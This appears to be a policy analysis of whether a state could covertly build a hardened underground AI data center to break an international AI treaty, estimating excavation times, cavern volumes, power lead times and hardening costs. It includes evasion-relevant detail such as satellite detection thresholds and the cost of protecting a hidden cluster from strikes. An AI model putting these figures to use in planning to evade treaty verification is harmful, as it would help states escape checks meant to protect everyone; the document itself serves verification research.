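# Build time of hardened underground sites and the obsolescence of AI chips

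## Why might slow tunnelling defeat a hidden AI site?

A hardened underground data center is a computing site in a cavern, tunnel or bunker, where rock or reinforced concrete shields the machines from attack. Such sites come up in discussions of international limits on artificial intelligence (AI) because a state that had signed a limit and meant to break it could hide the forbidden computers there from satellite cameras. A common objection is that tunnels take years to dig and a new generation of AI chips appears every one to two years, so the site would be out of date by the time it opened.

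### The parts of an AI data center

Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public records of large computing sites, defines an AI data center as one or more neighbouring buildings that share a hardware owner or operator and run hardware specialised for AI. Builders first complete the shell, which is the empty building or excavated space, including its structure. They then install power equipment, cooling, a network and the computers, a stage called the fit-out. The computers matter because of their accelerators, or AI chips, which are processors built for the arithmetic of AI training and use, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU.

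Networking the chips is a large job. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites a reference design in which 8,192 accelerators need 256 switches in a lower tier and 36 in an upper one. Copper cable between racks works over about 3 metres and the usual optical cable over about 50, so the machines have to stand close together. Staff must also be able to reach the racks, even underground. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, roughly one every three hours.

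A site's size can be measured in facility power or in H100-equivalents. Facility power is the most electricity the data center can draw, in megawatts (MW), including cooling and losses. An H100-equivalent is the computing performance of one Nvidia H100, so sites that use different chips can be compared. Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, runs on Google's own TPUs. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page, updated in September 2026, it has a capacity of about 199,000 H100-equivalents, on 237 MW of power for the computing equipment. Epoch AI projects 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028. Computing capacity would grow about four and a half times while power grew by two thirds, because newer chips do more computing per watt.

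Estimates of how much power an H100 needs depend on what they include. Teague and colleagues put 100,000 H100s at about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with the rest of the servers and the switches. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate about 130 MW for the same number. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use a round figure of 10 MW for 10,000. Leaving out the chips-only figure, these estimates imply that one megawatt can run roughly 650 to 1,000 H100s.

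### Why a state might hide computing

Researchers have drafted several agreements that would cap AI development. One of the strictest is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The agreement would halt dangerous advances in capability until the work can go ahead safely. Such drafts usually cap the total number of arithmetic operations a developer may use to train one system. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found numerical limits in four. The MIRI draft would ban training outright from 10^24 operations, another from 10^25, and the remaining two from 10^27. The MIRI draft would also require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s.

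The drafters attach their rules to hardware because inspectors can count chips and few companies can make them. The capacity a state reports is called declared computing, and the other parties check it. A secret site would probably involve both types of cheating described in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024): running a forbidden training job, and operating a data center that breaks the agreed limits on size, number or location.

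The motive for building a hidden site is an old one in arms control. If one party holds back while another secretly carries on, the first falls behind and gains little safety. Scher and Thiergart add that the gains from a more capable system go mostly to the state that has it, while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone, so a government that thinks the risk fairly low may find cheating attractive. They expect such a government to spend billions of dollars on its AI project and potentially billions more on evading the checks. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post defending a plan for a coordinated slowdown, lists covert projects as one of the two major risks of any such deal, although its author worries more that the deal will collapse.

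### Hardened and covert are different things

A hardened site can survive an attack because it is protected by rock or a reinforced structure. A covert site is one whose existence or use a state hides from the other parties to an agreement. The Cheyenne Mountain Complex in Colorado, a command post that the US military cut into granite in the 1960s, is hardened but publicly known. An ordinary warehouse filled with undeclared accelerators is covert as long as other governments believe it to be a warehouse, but a single bomb would wreck it.

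A state that broke an AI agreement might want a site that is both secret and protected by rock, because the rock would still protect it after someone found it. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called in *TIME* for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike, a proposal that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) mentions. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect capable states to threaten sabotage against any rival project that looks like a danger to their survival, whether or not there is an agreement.

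A larger site is also harder to disguise as a warehouse. Modern AI data centers give off so much heat that they need cooling equipment around the building or on the roof, and Epoch AI uses that equipment to help identify them in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the chillers at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents look like those on a hospital or a supermarket. At 10,000, or about 10 MW, the computers fit into about 2,000 square metres, but their cooling equipment seems too large for the building. The two conclude that satellites can reliably find data centers above that size if nobody is trying to hide them, but acknowledge that this threshold rests on a single open-source test. They cannot rule out deliberately concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult.

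### Underground sites in the verification literature

People who work on checking AI agreements take the possibility of hidden underground datacenters seriously. In 2024, Wasil and colleagues listed "concealing datacenters underground" in a table of evasion techniques, as a way to evade satellites and other remote sensing. The two longest mid-2025 preprints on checking AI agreements also discuss it.

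In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, an American policy research institute, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) discuss a state that hides a data center from satellites by putting it under water. They note that few companies have the experience to build one, so the contract itself could expose the state. In a footnote, they add that a state that foresaw this might instead build underground or inside what looks like another kind of facility. They expect either choice to cost more than an open data center and to require more accomplices, any of whom could become a whistleblower. The footnote doesn't estimate how long the digging would take.

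The other is Scher and Thiergart's report, dated November 2024 and posted as a preprint in June 2025. They list geophysical sensing, already used to detect underground construction, among the tools of national intelligence agencies, but warn that it may not distinguish a data center from other excavations. They also think it would be "too easy" to build secret data centers or hide AI chips among other computers. They recommend tracking the chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for buildings. Their entry on underground construction gives no build time either.

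In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report published in July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues write that satellite images and intelligence work are good for showing the broad outline of a rival's investment in computing and power. They also advise states to keep AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible. Scher and Thiergart similarly advise keeping it away from military facilities, where outside inspectors are least welcome. Many existing bunkers are military facilities, so a cluster inside one would be awkward to inspect even if its location were known.

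Interest has since grown, but later work adds little detail. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed in July 2026, only Scher and Thiergart's includes geophysical sensing, and the review doesn't estimate the size at which it would fail. Teague and colleagues judged in September 2026 that a state would sooner evade an agreement with an underground or disguised site on land than with one on the seabed. The worry has also reached general audiences: a speaker on the Center for Humane Technology's *We Need AI Treaties* podcast imagines a government that promises restraint and then builds in secret in a bunker or a buried data center. These discussions assume that a state could have an underground site, while the objection about tunnelling time concerns the years it would take to build one.

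### The objection, step by step

The objection is easier to test with a hypothetical site that has 100 MW of facility power in new rock caverns. Its build time, from first excavation to first useful computation, is assumed to be four years, though real underground projects vary widely. At the power figures above, 100 MW would run about 65,000 to 100,000 H100s, which is near the top of the range that Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out. They expect satellites to find surface sites a tenth of this size.

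The objection then runs as follows.

1. A new hardened site takes years to build. The example site takes four.
2. Chip generations turn over every one to two years. Teague and colleagues put the interval at 12 to 18 months. Two to four generations would therefore come out while the state was still digging and fitting out.
3. The site's chips have lost most of their value by the time it opens. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which computing per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. Over four years that compounds to roughly 6.5 times, so a rival with the same 100 MW and brand-new chips would have more than six times the computing of the example site.
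4. A state that can work this out in advance will not build the site.

Delay is expensive for commercial data centers, according to a model by the Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American foreign-policy institute. In the model, which compares data center economics across countries, a one-year delay costs a US facility more than doubling its electricity price would, and about three times as much as moderate tariffs on servers. Computing equipment makes up the large majority of the capital cost and costs much the same everywhere, so countries differ most in speed. But the model concerns countries competing to host an industry. A government hiding a cluster from treaty inspectors has no customers to lose to a faster competitor, so a lost year would have to harm it in some other way.

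### Two assumptions behind it

Slow tunnelling leads to old chips only if the state buys the chips when it starts digging, which excavation doesn't require. The state can install accelerators during the fit-out, at the end of construction. If it bought them in the fourth year, the example site would open with new hardware even after slow tunnelling, so step 3 would be false although step 1 was true.

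A state might still have to buy its chips early because of the agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten believe that the parties could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored building, because so few companies make the chips and their key components. If that worked, a secret site could use only accelerators that the state had set aside before the tracking began, and these would age in storage during the digging. The age of the chips on opening day therefore depends at least as much on the terms of the agreement, and how well the parties enforce them, as on the speed of tunnelling.

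The other assumption, in step 3, is that a cluster's value depends on keeping up with the leading developers, who replace or add to their hardware all the time. That is the right measure for a company selling access to the best model on the market, but a state evading an agreement may care instead about whether the hidden cluster can do what the agreement forbids. An H100 stored for four years still calculates as fast as it did when new, and the legal limit may not have changed. Based on the chip performance in Teague and colleagues' tables, 65,000 H100s running at full theoretical speed would pass 10^25 operations in about two days. A real training run might take two or three times as long, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

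A looser limit strengthens the objection. At 10^27 operations, the same chips would need about six months at full theoretical speed and more than a year in practice, while a cluster six times as fast would finish within months. The chips' age also matters more if the leading developers are outside the agreement and free to expand. If they are inside it and have stopped expanding, the old cluster has much less to catch up with.

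## How long does a new underground site take to build?

Builders of several large rock caverns have published dates and volumes that can be used to check the example site's four-year build time. One cavern is an ice rink, one stores liquid propane, and two will house physics experiments. None holds a data center. *Excavation of a 69-m diameter and 94-m high cavern* (Asaoka, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) compares ten underground sites around the world but leaves out military ones because information about them isn't public. The dates below therefore come from civilian projects, and a military project could be faster or slower.

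### Ground investigation and access

Builders first investigate the rock. Asaoka and colleagues describe this work at Hyper-Kamiokande, a Japanese neutrino detector whose main cavern lies about 600 metres underground. The team spent the 2020 fiscal year on large-scale investigations, digging 96 metres of small exploratory tunnels, drilling 725 metres of boreholes and measuring the stress already in the rock. They measured the stress because a new cavern shifts that load onto the rock around it.

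Because of the measurements, the team increased the planned rise of the domed roof from 14 metres to 21, although this meant more digging and a longer schedule. With a 14-metre rise, the rock above the roof would have failed to a depth of about 20 metres in their worst case. Their longest steel anchors were 22 metres and needed about 4 metres of grip in sound rock, so they would have been too short to hold the roof up reliably.

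A data center's shape would be easier to dig than Hyper-Kamiokande's. The stability of a long, tunnel-like cavern depends mainly on its width, and rows of computers fit well into a hall 20 metres wide, while Hyper-Kamiokande needed 69 metres. Engineers would still have to investigate the rock first, which can take up to a year. For the Gjøvik Olympic Mountain Hall, a Norwegian ice rink 61 metres wide, the project's engineering firm, Multiconsult, lists core drilling, seismic surveys, stress measurements and calculations of how far the roof would sag. The example site's four years don't include this stage because most of it comes before excavation starts, though geologists can keep updating their model as the tunnels advance, as they did in Japan.

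Crews then cut a portal, the entrance in the hillside, and drive an access tunnel towards the site of the caverns. In hard rock they usually drill holes in the face, fill them with explosive and blast. They then clear the rubble, knock down loose pieces, spray the fresh surface with concrete and pin it with steel bolts. At Hyper-Kamiokande each round of this work advanced the tunnel by 3 to 4 metres.

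Tunnels typically advance 40 to 70 metres a week, according to an overview that the Norwegian tunnelling society wrote decades ago and later put online (NFF, 2020). At that pace, a one-kilometre tunnel takes 14 to 25 weeks. The figure assumes ten 7.5-hour shifts a week, less than half the total hours, so a government that ran the site day and night could go faster.

Reaching the cavern can take much longer than digging one tunnel. The Japanese crews started their access tunnel in May 2021 and the main cavern 18 months later, in November 2022. They also needed tunnels to the top and bottom of the cavern, a ring tunnel around it, and separate caverns for water-purifying equipment. The crews who dug the caverns for the Deep Underground Neutrino Experiment (DUNE) in South Dakota could use an existing shaft. But according to Fermilab, the American physics laboratory that hosts the experiment,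 they had to take their heavy machines apart, send the pieces down the shaft and reassemble them almost 1.5 kilometres underground.

### Excavation, rock support and waterproofing

Crews dig a tall cavern from the top down, and progress is slowest at the roof. At Hyper-Kamiokande, they excavated the dome outwards from its centre in six rings. After every quarter to third of a ring, they installed long anchors, which are steel strands fixed deep in sound rock and tensioned at the surface. The dome took about 11 months. Based on its dimensions, its volume was a little under 50,000 cubic metres, so crews removed roughly 4,000 cubic metres of rock a month.

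The pace nearly tripled below the dome. The crews blasted the floor downwards in 19 steps of 3 to 4 metres and removed about 270,000 cubic metres of rock in 21 months. They timed the blasts for shift changes, when workers were leaving anyway. Some crews put concrete and anchors on the outer wall while others blasted the core, so most of the rock support took no extra time.

Removing the rubble was a key factor in the pace of digging, according to the project's announcement, which the Swiss Academy of Sciences (SCNAT) republished. The crews dug a vertical shaft 3.4 metres wide down the middle of the future cavern, dropped the rubble through it and loaded it onto trucks at the bottom. A second digging crew therefore helps little if both crews have to send their rock out through the same tunnel.

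Poor rock can still delay construction. The rock above one of the approach tunnels was poorer than the Japanese team had expected, so they had to revise the last stages of the excavation. The walls also needed extra reinforcement, which required large scaffolding. The main cavern was finished about six months late, according to ICRR, the University of Tokyo institute that hosts the project.

They had little trouble with groundwater, because the water table lay below the cavern floor and old mine tunnels nearby had probably drained the area. Other sites can be wetter. NFF notes that crews tunneling under Norwegian cities have to grout extensively before they dig, pumping a sealing mix into the rock to keep groundwater from draining away. A data center would probably also need a waterproof lining or an inner roof, because computers need dry air. Crews can line one hall while they dig the next.

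### Power supply, fit-out and commissioning

Getting power can take longer than constructing the building. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) cites industry figures showing that in the United States, builders finish the shell of an ordinary data center in 18 to 24 months, but the average wait for power is four years. Most of the work of supplying power happens outside the caverns, so a state can order transformers, lay cables and build a substation or a power plant while crews are still digging.

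Finished halls stand idle if the power is late. Globaia (2026), which republishes Epoch AI's construction records, includes an example from Microsoft's SAT14 site in San Antonio, Texas. Workers had almost cleared the land by February 2022. The first building was ready before its substation, and Epoch AI doesn't count it as operational until July 2024.

Fit-out takes less time. For surface sites, Epoch AI assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation, and sets a later date if satellite images show that cooling or power is still missing. Fit-out inside a mountain will probably take longer, because every transformer, pipe and rack has to come in through the tunnels.

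In commissioning, the last stage, engineers run the power and cooling systems under load, test the network and replace faulty parts. They can commission each hall as it is finished, so some halls can start computing while others are still empty. Surface builders already open their largest sites in stages. Underground, crews would have to seal off the working halls from dust and keep any blasting a safe distance away.

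### What finished caverns took

The four projects in the table have usable dates. Showcaves' *Gjøvik olympiske fjellhall* gives the first day of construction and the opening day of the ice rink. Equinor (2001), then called Statoil, announced the first blast for the propane cavern at its Mongstad refinery and the month it expected to finish. Osaka Metropolitan University's *Hyper-Kamiokande Cavern Excavation Completed* (2025) gives the planned start of measurements for Hyper-Kamiokande.

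| Project | Work begins | Excavation ends | First use | Volume of rock | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gjøvik ice rink, Norway | April 1991 | After nine months of blasting and rock support | May 1993 | 140,000 m³ | Multiconsult; Showcaves |
| Mongstad propane cavern, Norway | November 2001 | Not given | November 2003 (planned) | 60,000 m³ of storage | Equinor |
| DUNE, South Dakota | 2021 | February 2024 | Before the end of 2028 (planned) | About 190,000 m³ in three caverns | Fermilab; Asaoka and colleagues |
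| Hyper-Kamiokande, Japan | May 2021 | July 2025 | 2028 (planned) | 479,000 m³, of which 321,000 m³ in the main cavern | Asaoka and colleagues; Osaka Metropolitan University |

The long gaps between excavation and first use at the two physics sites are a poor guide to build times for data centers, because rows of standard server racks are much simpler to install than physics detectors. The Japanese team has to build a steel tank for 258,000 cubic metres of ultra-pure water and line it with about 20,000 light sensors. The DUNE team will fill its detectors with liquid argon.

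The digging itself is a better guide. At Gjøvik the crews removed 140,000 cubic metres in nine months, or more than 15,000 a month, helped by a shallow site with only 25 to 50 metres of rock overhead. The DUNE crews blasted for almost two years and brought up close to 800,000 tons, about 265,000 cubic metres if these are US tons. That is roughly 11,000 a month, although Fermilab (2024) describes the whole excavation as a three-year job. Hyper-Kamiokande averaged just under 10,000 a month over the four years, including tunnels. A reasonable range for one large site is therefore 10,000 to 15,000 cubic metres a month.

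Preparation can be quick when the owner is in a hurry. A rock fall had damaged the propane cavern at Mongstad, and the crew fired the first blast for its replacement 16 days after the partners signed the contract. They still expected to need two years for a cavern less than half the size of the ice rink.

These projects were all finished, or at least fully dug, and then written about. Workers reportedly dug at China's underground 816 nuclear plant for about 17 years before the government abandoned it. The digging itself may not have been slow, since governments also delay and cancel military projects when their plans change. But a hidden data center would also be a government project, and could be delayed or canceled for the same reason.

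### How much rock the example site needs

Koopmanschap and Barten give a figure of roughly 2,000 square metres for 10 MW. At that ratio, 100 MW would need 20,000 square metres, or 200,000 cubic metres if the halls are 10 metres high.

The floor area looks plausible. If a rack of H100 servers draws 40 kW and takes up 3 square metres, including its share of the aisle, then 10 MW needs 250 racks and 750 square metres. That leaves well over half of the floor for the network, power distribution and pumps.

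If anything, 200,000 cubic metres is an overestimate. The example site's 100 MW is facility power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) takes facility power to be about 1.2 to 1.4 times IT power, the power for the computing hardware alone. That leaves 70 to 85 MW for the computers. The halls could also be lower, or have two floors, because a server rack is only a little taller than a person.

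The estimate leaves out tunnels, plant rooms and the large outdoor cooling equipment. At Hyper-Kamiokande, the access tunnels and side caverns added about 50% to the volume of the main cavern. At DUNE, the utility cavern and tunnels added about 70% to the volume of the two detector caverns. Adding 50% brings the example site to 300,000 cubic metres. A state that also wanted its chillers, generators and fuel inside the mountain would need to excavate more.

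Denser racks would shrink the halls. Nvidia's recent 72-chip racks draw roughly 120 kW, three times the 40 kW above, so the same total power needs about a third of the floor area. But the plant rooms would stay the same size, because 100 MW of electricity produces the same heat however tightly the computers are packed. The table assumes the tunnels stay the same too.

| Site | Computing halls | Tunnels and plant rooms | Total |
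|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MW, 40 kW racks | 200,000 m³ | 100,000 m³ | 300,000 m³ |
| 100 MW, 120 kW racks | 70,000 m³ | 100,000 m³ | 170,000 m³ |
| 1 GW, 40 kW racks | 2 million m³ | 1 million m³ | 3 million m³ |
| 1 GW, 120 kW racks | 700,000 m³ | 1 million m³ | 1.7 million m³ |

With ordinary racks, the example site would be slightly larger than DUNE. At 10,000 to 15,000 cubic metres a month, the crews would need 20 to 30 months to dig it. With dense racks they would need 11 to 17 months.

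A 1 GW site would require more excavation than the powerhouse cavern at Baihetan in China, often called the largest of its kind, even with dense racks, and more than twice as much with ordinary ones. Asaoka and colleagues estimate that cavern's volume at 1.3 million cubic metres. When NFF wrote its overview, Norway was excavating 4 to 5 million cubic metres a year for all its tunnels and caverns. At the pace of a single site, 3 million cubic metres would take 17 to 25 years. To finish in about two years, a state would need the equivalent of ten such sites working in parallel, each with its own route for removing rubble. The tunnels might not grow in proportion to the halls, which would save some digging.

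### From first blast to first computation

In a fast case, these figures put the build time for the 100 MW site at just under two years, close to the 25 months that the Gjøvik ice rink took. Crews drive a one-kilometre access tunnel in five months, then dig the remaining 150,000 cubic metres for a site with dense racks in ten months, at the pace of Gjøvik. Lining, fit-out and commissioning take another eight months, three more than Epoch AI's figure for a surface site.

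The slow case follows Hyper-Kamiokande. The access tunnels and plant caverns take 18 months. Excavating the halls for ordinary racks takes another 20 months at 10,000 cubic metres a month, and finishing the site takes a year, for a total of 50 months, or a little over four years. So the example site is near the slow end of the range, although a state could easily lose another year to bad rock or changes of plan.

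### How surface sites compare

Companies build data centers much faster on open ground. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (November 2025) gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to 1 GW of facility power, though several of the dates behind this range were still forecasts. The shortest build time was for Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which its owner expected to take 12 months.

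Newer records show it took longer. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* page, workers began clearing land next to an existing building on 28 February 2025. The site had 490 MW of IT power in April 2026 and 946 MW in mid-June. Including cooling and losses, the facility's total power must have passed 1 GW between those dates, 13 to 15.5 months after the start. The bottom of the range should therefore be a little over a year.

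Other sites also missed their forecast dates. Epoch AI expected Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to reach 1 GW in January 2026, but Epoch AI's later power figures imply that it did so in February or March. Meta's Prometheus in Ohio was due in May. In November it still wasn't among the five largest sites that Epoch AI lists. The smallest of those five had 473 MW of IT power, so Prometheus can't have been near 1 GW.

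Epoch AI's dates are partly based on satellite images, which gives them an advantage over the dates for the caverns. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared company announcements with images of two sites, in Memphis and the United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies. Nobody can check a cavern from above this way, so we usually have to rely on its builders' dates.

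For the example site, a surface data center of about 100 MW is a fairer comparison than one of 1 GW. A 42 MW building in Norway used by CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, was ready about 18 months after construction began, according to Globaia's copy of the records. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years for an ordinary large data center. The fastest builders take less time. Colossus 2 had its first 239 MW of IT power in under eight months, partly because the building already existed. Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed* cites about 15 months for large clusters at other firms.

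Building in rock takes between about six months and a little over two years longer than a surface build of 18 to 24 months. Ground investigation would add another year if the state hadn't already surveyed the site. Compared with a crash project like Colossus 2, the extra time is closer to one and a half to three and a half years. The objection that a hardened site is slower to build is correct, but an ordinary data center would also take much of the four years that a hardened site needs.

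### Does digging or power set the pace?

For a company building on the surface, the main constraint on build time is usually power. In the investment model in Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition*, the time it takes to get power matters most. Even Colossus 2 had to wait briefly for power. In early September 2025 the site had enough chillers for 200 MW, but workers hadn't fully connected the gas turbines, and Epoch AI dates the first cluster to October. The owner had put the turbines across the state border in Mississippi, possibly to get faster approval. According to Cleanview's *Colossus 1 & 2*, the site had about 1.3 GW of generating capacity by 2026, mainly gas and batteries, with no grid power.

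A government building underground can put its own site at the front of the queue for grid power, or order a power plant on the day the digging starts. It then has two to four years to get 100 MW connected. The Memphis example suggests that this is enough time for a state that can buy turbines and fuel, so excavation would normally take longer than getting power. Power would take longer only if the state had to wait about as long as an ordinary American customer. Building underground would then add little or no time, because a surface site would have to wait just as long for its electricity.

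The build time of a 1 GW site depends on how many digging crews the state can put to work. Epoch AI estimates two to three years for a very large data center with its own power plant. Ten crews in good rock could dig the caverns in about the same time, so either the digging or the power plant could finish last. With two or three crews, the digging would take most of a decade and finish long after the power plant was ready.

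## What does a hardened megawatt cost?

Most of the money in an AI data center goes to computers, whether the site is above or below ground. Epoch AI's *Methodology* puts the capital cost at $38 million per MW of IT power, with $26 million for servers and network equipment and $12 million for construction. Construction covers the building, its power and cooling equipment, the land and the utility works. The cost per MW of facility power is lower, typically about $30 million, because some of that power runs the cooling instead of computers. At the same split, that is roughly $20 million for computers and $10 million for construction. A surface site with the example site's 100 MW would cost about $3 billion.

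### How the surface estimates differ

Published figures differ partly because they use different units. Epoch AI's estimate of the typical cost has barely changed since November 2025, although it was $44 million per MW then and is $38 million per MW now. The older figure was per MW of server power, which leaves out some of the other computing hardware on the site, while the current one is per MW of IT power. Epoch AI takes IT power to be 1.14 times server power, so the older figure converts to $38.6 million per MW of IT power.

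Figures from the property company JLL add up to a similar total. Its *2026 Global Data Center Market Outlook* gives a global average construction cost of $10.7 million per MW in 2025 and forecasts $11.3 million for 2026. The tenant's own technical equipment, which these figures exclude, can add as much as $25 million per MW, bringing the total to about $36 million.

Newer hardware may cost more. According to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, the chairman of Foxconn, which assembles AI servers, expects a 1 GW site built on Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion. Up to 3,557 racks at about $9.1 million each would account for $32 billion of that, a little over two thirds, which is close to Epoch AI's split. The Carnegie Endowment cites Bank of America research that puts computing equipment's share at about 80%. The calculations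 below use Epoch AI's split, which gives construction a larger share of the cost and so, if anything, overstates what hardening adds.

The construction figures are less independent than they seem. Epoch AI bases the building costs in its annual cost model on an index from Turner & Townsend, a construction consultancy, and Carnegie Endowment uses the same index to adjust costs between countries. The average in the 2026 index is $12.06 million per MW in North America, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf leads the world on data center construction costs* (2026). It is $12.76 million in Europe and $9.93 million in the Middle East. According to a report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, *الإمارات بين الأسواق الخمسة الأقل تكلفة لبناء مراكز البيانات*, the benchmark is an air-cooled site with 60 MW of IT power, and the figures exclude land, utility connections and computers. AI sites in the United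 States cost around 10% more to build than the benchmark, largely because they need more cooling.

Location affects cost more than the type of cooling does. The Standard's *Asia emerges as data center hotspot, Japan ranks priciest for construction* reports that, in the same index, Tokyo is the most expensive of 62 markets at $18.28 per watt and Shanghai the cheapest at $5.79. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* estimates that a 400 MW site costs about $2.4 billion to construct in China and $4 billion in the United States, or $6 million and $10 million per MW. A state with low building costs could spend the difference on a good deal of excavation, although ChinaTalk adds that export controls leave Chinese sites with less efficient chips.

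Design also affects cost. Loizeau, an analyst at the consultancy Analysys Mason, reports in *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (2026) that newer cloud companies build AI sites for roughly half the capital cost per MW of conventional cloud facilities. This is compatible with the 10% premium, which compares liquid-cooled and air-cooled sites of similar size. Turner & Townsend's *Data centre construction cost trends* points out that some AI sites can save money by omitting the backup equipment that cloud customers expect. A hidden site used for training might do the same, since a training run can restart from a saved copy after a power cut.

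### What the shell contributes

Turner & Townsend also break down the construction cost of liquid-cooled data centers in the United States. The building, including its interior, accounts for only 9%. Mechanical equipment, mainly cooling, accounts for 33%, electrical equipment for 48%, and the main contractor's site costs and fees for the remaining 10%. At $10 million per MW, that is about $0.9 million for the building, $3.3 million for mechanical equipment, $4.8 million for electrical equipment and $1 million for the contractor.

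A cavern replaces the building shell, which accounts for $0.9 million of the $30 million cost of a megawatt. The state still has to buy everything else, including the same computers. So even a shell that cost five times as much as an ordinary building would add only about $3.6 million per megawatt.

A state that built its own power plant for a hardened site would pay extra, but it might have to build one for a surface site too. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, doubling the price of gas turbines for a 100 MW site lowers the site's value by $168 million, which suggests that the turbines cost around $2 million per MW.

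### The price of the rock

The excavation cost per megawatt is the volume per megawatt multiplied by the price of a cubic metre of finished cavern. The example site needs about 300,000 cubic metres with ordinary racks, or 3,000 per MW, and 1,700 per MW with dense racks. At 3,000 cubic metres per MW, each $100 increase in the price of a cubic metre adds $0.3 million per MW, which is 1% of the surface site's cost per MW, including its computers.

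The price per cubic metre depends on the rock, the depth, local wages and how much concrete and waterproofing the hall needs. The cases here use assumed prices of $200 at the low end and $2,000 at the high end, not contract prices. The range is wide so that it covers both a shallow cavern in sound rock with a thin layer of sprayed concrete and a deep one in poor rock with a full lining.

In the low case, with dense racks, the caverns and tunnels add $0.3 million per MW, or $34 million for the whole site, which is less than the ordinary building would have cost. In the high case, with ordinary racks, they add $6 million per MW, or $600 million in total. Excavation would have to cost $10,000 per cubic metre to double the cost of the site, including its computers.

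Companies that run underground data centers nevertheless regard them as expensive. Miller (2026), in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*, writes that they don't suit every customer or location, and that most occupy existing caves, mines or military shelters. This is consistent with the figures above, because a company that rents out space usually leaves the computers to its tenants. It therefore compares the cost of the underground space with $10 million of construction, while a state that pays for everything compares it with $30 million.

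### Protection against attack

Besides rock cover, a hardened site needs blast doors at its entrances, and every air intake needs a valve that closes when a pressure wave arrives. A nearby explosion also shakes the ground, so builders may mount racks and transformers on springs or dampers. Metal shielding around the halls, with filters on each cable that passes through it, protects the electronics from an electromagnetic pulse, the burst of radio energy that a nuclear explosion can produce.

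A site needs roughly as many blast doors as it has entrances, so the cost of doors per megawatt falls as the site grows. The cost of shielding depends on the surface area of the halls, and the cost of shock mounting on the amount of equipment. Dense racks reduce the cost of shielding because they fit in smaller halls.

Cooling is harder to protect. The site has to get rid of nearly 100 MW of heat, and chillers or cooling towers on the surface are easy to hit. A bomb that destroyed them would stop the computers without damaging the cavern. A state could accept this risk and keep spare chillers inside the mountain. An attack would then interrupt the work but leave about $2 billion of computers intact. To keep computing through an attack, the state would need to protect both cooling and power, which together make up most of an ordinary construction budget.

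The low case assumes that the state protects only the computers, which adds 10% to ordinary construction costs. The high case assumes that it also protects the power and cooling, which doubles them. Both increases are assumptions, and they include the extra work of bringing equipment in through tunnels. Existing military bunkers are a poor guide to the cost per megawatt because their designers had to keep a command staff alive and in contact with the outside, which takes far less electricity than running AI chips. Miller notes that there is deliberately little public information about the underground command sites in recent wars.

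### A low and a high case

The table gives the cost per MW of facility power.

| | Surface | Hardened, low case | Hardened, high case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and network | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| Ordinary construction | $10 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Caverns and tunnels | None | $0.3 million | $6 million |
| Protection and harder installation | None | $1 million | $10 million |
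| Total per MW | $30 million | $31.3 million | $46 million |
| Total for 100 MW | $3.0 billion | $3.1 billion | $4.6 billion |

Hardening adds $1.3 million per MW in the low case and $16 million in the high case. In the high case, a hardened site costs 2.6 times as much as a surface site if computers are excluded, and about 1.5 times as much if they are included. With computers included, hardening accounts for 4% of the total cost in the low case and 35% in the high case. The table doesn't subtract the cost of the ordinary building that the cavern replaces, because the halls would still need floors, partitions and probably an inner roof.

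Protection adds more to the premium than digging in both cases, and its cost is less certain. A state that expected sabotage or a few drones would be near the low case, while one that expected repeated strikes with heavy bombs would be near the high case and might want more rock overhead than either case allows for.

At Foxconn's $47 million per MW, the same high-case premium would add 34% instead of 53%. Hardening therefore adds a smaller percentage to the cost as the computers get more expensive, provided newer machines don't need much more space or cooling per megawatt.

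### Cost overruns

Poor rock makes a cavern more expensive as well as slower to build. At Hyper-Kamiokande, for example, the higher dome and extra wall reinforcement required more digging and more steel. Delays also add to the cost, because the owner usually has to keep paying for crews and machines while engineers work out what to do.

If excavation cost twice its estimate, the total would rise only modestly. It would go from $46 million to $52 million per MW in the high case, an overrun of 13%, and increase by $0.3 million per MW in the low case. The accompanying delay could easily matter more to the state than the added cost.

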